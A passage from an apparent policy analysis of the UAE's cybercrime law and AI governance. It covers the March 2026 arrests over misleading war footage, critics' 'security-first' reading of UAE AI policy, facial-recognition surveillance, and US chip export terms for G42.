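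The whole process can take more than three weeks, and under Article 64 people must still follow the order while they object to it. Three weeks is fairly quick for a court case but slow for news, so a resident who wins the right to repost a video of an attack may get it after most people have lost interest.

### Posts from abroad

Article 69 extends the law to people outside the UAE in several situations, including when the crime affects the country's security or interests, or harms a citizen or resident. All three cases above could qualify. The law would cover someone in London who posts the fake video of the tower, or a fraudster who phones the accountant from another country.

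To arrest a suspect abroad, the UAE would need another country to hand them over, or would have to wait for them to visit. Blocking a website based abroad is easier, because Article 66 lets the Attorney General do so if the site contains one of the security crimes or threatens national security or the economy.

### Who uses these powers?

The law defines the competent authorities as the federal or local authorities "concerned with electronic and cyber security". The Cybersecurity Council seems to fit that description, but the law doesn't name it or any other body. The preamble lists only the constitution and earlier laws, including the 2012 law that created the National Electronic Security Authority. The Council's absence from it therefore means little, even though the Cabinet had approved the Council almost ten months before the law's date.

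The bodies known to have acted are the prosecutors, the police and the media regulator. The public prosecutor blocked access to several accounts on X, including those of the Saudi state-owned channel Al Arabiya, according to *Criminalizing Truth*, a May 2026 joint statement signed by the Committee to Protect Journalists, the digital rights group SMEX and more than 20 others. The statement also reports that Meta restricted accounts in Saudi Arabia and the UAE after government requests under local cybercrime laws, but it doesn't identify the agencies that made the requests.

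The National Media Authority looks for misleading posts. Its secretary general, Mohammed Saeed Al Shehhi, said it had used AI to find them before, during and after the attacks on the UAE in 2026, and had worked with other government bodies and the platforms to tackle them (Ali, 2026, *How AI helped the UAE fight fake news during recent attacks*). He also said people must remain responsible for verification and decisions.

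The Cybersecurity Council's visible role is advisory. It warns the public about deepfakes and other AI threats, and it was a partner in the police conference panel at which Al Shehhi spoke. It could also help prosecutors out of public view, for example by tracing the source of a coordinated campaign. The federal prosecution has a seat on Al Kuwaiti's cyber threats committee, so prosecutors and the Council already have a formal channel. Article 70 allows the Minister of Justice to give government employees the power to detect offences under the law, but there is no public sign that the Council's staff have received it.

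### The arrests of March 2026

The law had its biggest public test when Iran began attacking the UAE with missiles and drones on 28 February 2026. That day the Public Prosecution warned people not to share rumours or content from unknown sources. On 6 March the Attorney General, Hamad Al Shamsi, also warned them not to photograph the places hit, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE arrests over misleading posts* (2026).

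The National's *UAE arrests 35 people for publishing misleading videos amid Iran attacks* reports that the authorities announced the first 10 arrests on 14 March and another 25 the next day. Al Shamsi referred all 35 for expedited trials. Separately, Abu Dhabi Police announced on 14 March that they had arrested 45 people for filming incident sites and posting the footage with inaccurate information. The number arrested by Abu Dhabi Police later reached at least 375, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists.

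Investigators divided the 25 into three groups:

- **Genuine footage:** people who had shared real videos of missile interceptions or the aftermath, some with commentary or sound effects that officials said would cause panic.
- **Fabricated or misattributed footage:** people who had posted AI-made explosions, or old clips from other countries that they presented as coming from the UAE. Some had added flags or dates to make them more convincing.
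- **Praise for a hostile state:** people accused of glorifying its leaders and military actions.

The accusations against the first 10 defendants included sharing real interception videos and AI-made footage of landmarks under attack. Neither newspaper gives the size of each group, so it isn't clear how many of the 35 cases involved AI.

Officials also quoted different penalties. Al Shamsi cited at least one year in prison and a fine of at least AED 100,000, the ordinary penalty under Article 52. Dubai Police cited a minimum fine of AED 200,000, which applies during a crisis. A missile attack would surely count as a crisis, so the higher figure seems correct.

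None of the reports cited here gives a verdict for the 35 defendants. The closest comparison is an unrelated case from September 2026, in which Abu Dhabi's federal appeal court fined seven people AED 500,000 each, five times the ordinary minimum, for spreading false news that harmed the economy (Al Bayan's *إدانة وتغريم 7 متهمين بنشر وتداول أخبار وبيانات زائفة* (2026)). They had also colluded to raise poultry prices. The court confiscated their phones and closed an online account. The report doesn't mention prison, although Article 52 calls for at least a year.

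### Did sharing genuine footage break the law?

Khaleej Times reported that officials said real videos of interceptions could cause panic, expose the country's defences and help hostile accounts spread misleading stories. Noura Al Kaabi, a minister of state, later said the UAE had treated fake news as a security threat during the Iran war (Al Shouk, 2026, *Fake news treated as security threat during Iran war, says UAE minister*).

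The Committee to Protect Journalists and its co-signatories argue that limits on free expression must be precise, necessary and proportionate, and that the Gulf states' bans on documenting the attacks are none of these. They add that victims may need the footage as evidence, and that civilian videos have helped establish responsibility for war crimes.

Article 52 gives the panic argument some support. The law's definition of false data includes material that is misleading because of its context, so a recording of a real interception with added explosion noises could count as false. Article 52 also covers "provocative advertisements" that would spread terror or disturb the peace, and these don't have to be false. The Arabic word for "advertisements" in Al Bayan's account of the poultry case can also mean propaganda, so this part of Article 52 may be broader than the English translation suggests.

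A plain video of an interception, with no caption or added sound, is much harder to fit under Article 52. The video is true, and it doesn't contradict an official statement if the government has already announced the interception. Article 52 doesn't mention military secrets either, so prosecutors would have to rely on something vague like harm to "the public interest". Article 23, which covers images that would endanger the country's security, better fits the argument about defences, but Al Shamsi quoted the penalty in Article 52.

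Article 44 is even less useful to the government here. Its last paragraph applies only when someone alters an image to defame or insult a person, so it doesn't cover an unedited video of a missile. Other parts of the article cover genuine pictures, including photos of people in public places and of injured people who haven't consented, but only if the offender intended to invade someone's privacy. Those parts might apply to close-ups of casualties, but they would be hard to apply to pictures of a crowd looking up at the sky.

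The critics' case is strongest against the ban on contradicting official announcements. If the authorities announce that a fire is out and a resident posts a video of it still burning, the video is accurate but appears to break Article 52. The minimum sentence in a crisis is two years in prison, which would be very harsh for one accurate post. The critics go too far if they mean that Article 52 bans all documentation, because it punishes spreading material, not filming it. The warning against photographing incident sites came from the Attorney General.

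Their case is much weaker for AI-made videos of explosions that never happened. In the joint statement, they demand the release of people detained solely for filming, sharing or commenting on "footage of the attacks", which doesn't clearly include someone who fabricated a video of one. Article 52 already covers such videos as false news, so prosecutors don't need the ban on contradicting officials to pursue them.

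## How do outside observers judge the UAE's emphasis on security in governing AI?

Outside observers broadly agree that the UAE government directs AI closely, but they disagree about how much it does so for security. Al Khatib calls the country's AI industrial policy a "security regime" in *Beyond Techwashing*, a March 2024 chapter for the AI Now Institute, an American research group. Drawing on Seloom's *Securitising AI* (2025), Pericàs Riera (2026) describes Gulf AI policy as "security-oriented" in *EU–Arab Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. By contrast, the law firm Ashurst calls the UAE's approach "business-focused" in its guide, *UAE*.

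The critics' view, "security-first" for short, combines three claims that need separate tests:

- Security officials hold the decisive posts. This is true of Abu Dhabi's AI investment but not of federal AI policy.
- Binding rules protect systems and the state before individuals. This is largely true of criminal law and policing, but the rules written specifically for AI are mostly weak on both counts.
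- Security needs shape investment in AI. They increasingly do, though economic growth still seems to be the main reason for investing.

### Al Khatib's "security regime"

According to Al Khatib, the government sees AI as the infrastructure of a post-oil economy and wants a dominant place in it, an ambition that goes together with removing anything that might threaten that progress. The government also runs industrial policy from the top, while limits on trade unions and the press make it hard for anyone to object. Al Khatib writes that in 2022 a newspaper owned by Sheikh Mansour's firm sacked most of its staff for reporting on anger over energy prices. Al Khatib considers the security services' involvement central to the design of AI policy, "not incidental" to it.

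Much of the evidence concerns G42. Its chairman was also the National Security Advisor, and one of its companies worked with the Interior Ministry on a civil defence system. Al Khatib also links G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that left the app stores in 2019 after a New York Times investigation found that it tracked users' conversations and movements.

This is good evidence that the security establishment and the AI industry overlap, but weaker evidence that security is the goal. A government that only wanted to replace its oil income might also back a national champion, buy advanced chips and court OpenAI. The chapter also wrongly credits G42 with the Falcon language model, which came from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and at one point names the Prime Minister as the AI minister, though neither error affects the main argument.

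The most outdated part of Al Khatib's argument is the claim that the UAE keeps its independence by moving between the United States and China. Al Khatib cited G42's purchase in March 2023 of a stake worth more than $100 million in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, as an example. *Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also found that many Gulf governments would rather balance the two powers than choose between them. But G42 has since said that it sold its Chinese holdings, and its access to American chips now depends partly on becoming an American company.

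### A state-directed model

*The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, attributes the UAE's rise mainly to planning and money. The study scores the country out of five on each of five pillars: strategic vision, governance capacity, human capital, the innovation ecosystem and industrial capacity. The UAE's total of 17.5 out of 25 makes it an "advanced" AI power, one category below the top.

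The study praises the country's long-term strategy, its willingness to try new institutions and its use of public capital to attract private investment. It also finds several weaknesses:

- Expatriates make up 89% of the population, and the country came 22nd out of 24 in one index of how concentrated AI talent is.
- Data centres will put more pressure on scarce water and on the electricity grid.
- More than 50 chief AI officers work in government bodies across the country, but their real authority varies.
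- Fast decisions leave less room for public debate and independent oversight, which contributes to a middling score for governance.

None of the five pillars measures security, so the study can't show whether security comes first. But it gives a plausible account of the UAE's progress that relies little on security, which counts against the strongest version of Al Khatib's argument.

Google paid for the study, and the UAE embassy supports other work at the centre that produced it. Google also gained from the American decision in July 2026 to ease limits on chip exports to the UAE. The study's praise therefore deserves more caution than its criticisms, which Google and the embassy had less reason to welcome.

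### Who holds the decisive posts?

The case that security officials are in charge rests mainly on Sheikh Tahnoun, who is both National Security Advisor and chairman of the AIATC. He matters a great deal because Abu Dhabi has most of the money and the largest AI projects.

At the federal level, by contrast, the AI minister chairs the AI and Data Authority, and Al Kuwaiti has no leading role in the move to AI agents. Closeness to the ruling families may matter more than formal posts, but that would be just as true of economic policy, so it wouldn't show that security has a special place in AI.

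### Principles for AI, but no general law

The UAE has no general AI law. In *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) studied the national AI strategies of the six Gulf states and found that these states take a "soft regulation" approach, relying on strategies and ethical principles instead of binding rules.

The UAE government answers its critics by saying that it has set clear principles. It lists twelve in *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, including safety, data privacy, transparency, human oversight and action against algorithmic bias. The charter also encourages people to modify or remove systems that pose risks. Khaled Alnuaimi, an AI specialist at the UAE's National Experts Programme, defends the country's model as structured and layered in Ghaith (2026), *Behind UAE's AI growth is a governance model built to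 safeguard ethics*.

The charter covers much of what the critics want, but it isn't binding. Ray and colleagues point out that the UAE's ethical frameworks have no enforcement mechanism. If a bank's AI system turned down loan applicants because of their nationality, the applicants could make a good argument based on the charter, but it gives no body the power to order the bank to stop. They would need a remedy under another law.

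The country's international policy also gives security a fairly modest place. The UAE government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024) sets out six principles: advancement, collaboration, community, ethics, sustainability and safety. It mentions the Cybersecurity Council only under safety, as a body that helps secure the country's digital infrastructure. Most of the document is about innovation, partnerships and access to AI. It does support international rules against AI tools "intended to harm or destabilize nations", but in the same sentence it calls for protecting personal data and privacy.

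Critics call such documents ethics-washing, meaning that governments use them to look responsible while avoiding real limits. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* makes this charge and says the Gulf's ethical frameworks exempt security uses. The official summary of the UAE charter contains no such exemption, but the charter is unenforceable, so the police don't need one.

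The UAE government's summary of the AI security policy lists no penalty, whereas Abu Dhabi's health standard for AI, which protects patients as well as systems, carries sanctions. So the UAE does not reserve strict AI rules for protecting the state and rely only on voluntary ones to protect people.

### Surveillance and rights

The critics have a stronger case on policing. According to Pericàs Riera, Dubai's police use a camera system called Oyoon ("Eyes"), which identifies faces in real time and is meant to predict incidents as well as help officers respond to them. The Arab Center adds that Oyoon uses cameras in malls and hotels, and that Abu Dhabi has its own monitoring centre. The EU's AI Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions.

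One possible harm is that the system identifies the wrong person. The Arab Center notes that facial recognition tends to make more mistakes with darker-skinned women, and that migrants, who make up 88% of the UAE's residents by its count, would find it hard to challenge an error. A migrant whose residency depends on an employer could lose their job before the police correct the mistake.

The other is that people stop protesting or meeting because they expect the cameras to identify them. Amnesty International warned of this effect in a 2025 submission on digital surveillance, which Pericàs Riera cites. The German broadcaster DW says the UAE is probably the country in the region best placed to use AI forecasting to suppress dissent. That judgement is about what the government could do and doesn't establish that it has used forecasts this way. But a resident deciding whether to attend a protest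 may care more about what the cameras can do than about how often the police have used them.

The Arab Center's main example of repression is Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender. He was sentenced to ten years in 2018 and another 15 in a later mass trial, where the evidence included his messages to Human Rights Watch and Amnesty. The Arab Center presents the Cybercrime Law as one of the laws used to imprison people like him. That law took effect only in 2022, so it can't explain his first sentence, and the charge in the later trial was running a terrorist organisation. The case is strong evidence that the state punishes contact with rights groups, but it has little to do with AI.

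General ratings also support the critics. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors democracy, rated the UAE "Not Free" in its 2025 survey of political rights and civil liberties. Ray and colleagues report that the Center for AI and Digital Policy put the country in "Tier 4" of its 2026 index, citing weak independent oversight and a lack of laws on algorithmic transparency.

The UAE does much better in the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index 2024, which put it in the top tier with 45 other countries. That edition sorts countries into tiers instead of ranking them, so the official claims of first and fifth place both call for caution. The index measures a country's commitments in five areas: laws, technical measures, organisation, training and cooperation. It doesn't measure how well systems withstand attacks or how well a country protects privacy and free speech. A broad cybercrime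 law could raise a country's score while adding to rights groups' concerns.

The government presents security as a reason to trust the country. According to The National's *The UAE is leading the way in the global AI race* (2026), Sheikh Saif bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, said the government would give the data of nations and companies legal protection like that of embassies. That could reassure a foreign bank choosing a data centre, but it doesn't address the critics' main worry, which is the data of people who live in the UAE.

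### American concerns about G42

American officials worry instead that China could obtain American technology through G42. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had warned about the company's work with large Chinese firms. Two months later Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives' China committee, said the committee had found links between G42 and Chinese entities that support Beijing's military. He didn't release the documents, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

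G42 denied the allegations and said it had aligned itself commercially with American partners since 2022, Al Khatib reports. The ByteDance purchase in 2023 is hard to reconcile with that claim. G42 later said it had fully divested from Chinese companies, according to The Cipher Brief's *Security will be a Critical Aspect of New AI Center*, and it reportedly removed Huawei equipment from its data centres. But Ray and colleagues found that Lunate, a company with the same chairman as G42, had taken over G42's China fund. The break with China was therefore less complete than it first appeared, though it probably did reduce the risk to American chips, since Lunate doesn't run G42's data centres.

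Washington has since loosened its controls in stages. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to both G42 and the Saudi company Humain, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. A much broader rule took effect on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive advanced chips in the UAE:

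| Recipient | Terms |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No licence needed; state-owned companies and contractors don't share this status |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | No licence needed, and no expiry date |
| MGX | Licence still needed, but the department intends to review applications favourably |
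| Other companies | Licence needed unless the department approves them |

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply again to keep their status. The rule doesn't define that phrase. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. Selling a minority stake might not meet the requirement.

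Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics fear G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing. The American export rule requires every end user of an exported chip to be an approved entity, and older American restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply. But the rule has no specific terms on renting out remote access, which would let a customer use the chips without receiving them.

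Senator Elizabeth Warren also objected and called on the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its possible security risks. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) points out that MGX had used a digital currency linked to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, replied to the critics that the country's new export status would strengthen AI security. His company is one of the two with a deadline, so he has an obvious interest in the rule.

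The terms could tighten again. Hancock reported that in November 2026 senior members of Congress from both parties were pressing for new chip controls, some of them through the annual defence bill.

### Who enforces the chip terms?

The US Commerce Department decides which companies to approve, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Cybersecurity Council has no visible part in the decision. The department also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with "UAE authorities" to stop smuggling. The Federal Register notice doesn't name those authorities or mention the Cybersecurity Council.

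The Council could still help indirectly. If a G42 data centre counts as critical infrastructure, the Council's baseline requirements should apply there, and good security makes it harder to steal chips or AI models. But these are the UAE's own requirements, so breaking them wouldn't by itself break the American terms. As a government body, the Council may be able to receive advanced chips without a licence, which would make it a possible customer under the rule, not an enforcer. It might have a role under the two countries' broader AI agreement of May 2025, though no document cited here gives it one.

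### Security and the Abu Dhabi AI campus

The AI campus in Abu Dhabi is the best evidence that security shapes investment. The two governments announced it in May 2025 with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. That is more than ten times the 414 megawatts that Ray and colleagues give for all the country's existing data centres. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster that G42 is developing with American partners.

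The war with Iran exposed the risk of putting so much in one place. In September 2026, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the government was revising the plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) explains that a network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the single ten-square-mile campus. Ray and colleagues had recommended something similar in May, but also wanted the UAE to invest in sites outside the region.

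Construction has continued, and the first two buildings, with a capacity of 200 megawatts, were complete by 8 December 2026, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). That is 4% of the planned total, so the government can still move most of the project elsewhere.

The UAE is building AI infrastructure mainly for economic reasons. A February primer from the Middle East Institute (2026) treats economic diversification as central to the Gulf states' AI strategy, though it also describes national power as a critical motive. The UAE's own AI strategy sets a target for economic growth, and a government worried only about security would hardly have planned such a large and visible site within range of Iranian missiles. Security concerns have changed where the UAE builds and may soon change who owns G42, but they haven't stopped the government from building.
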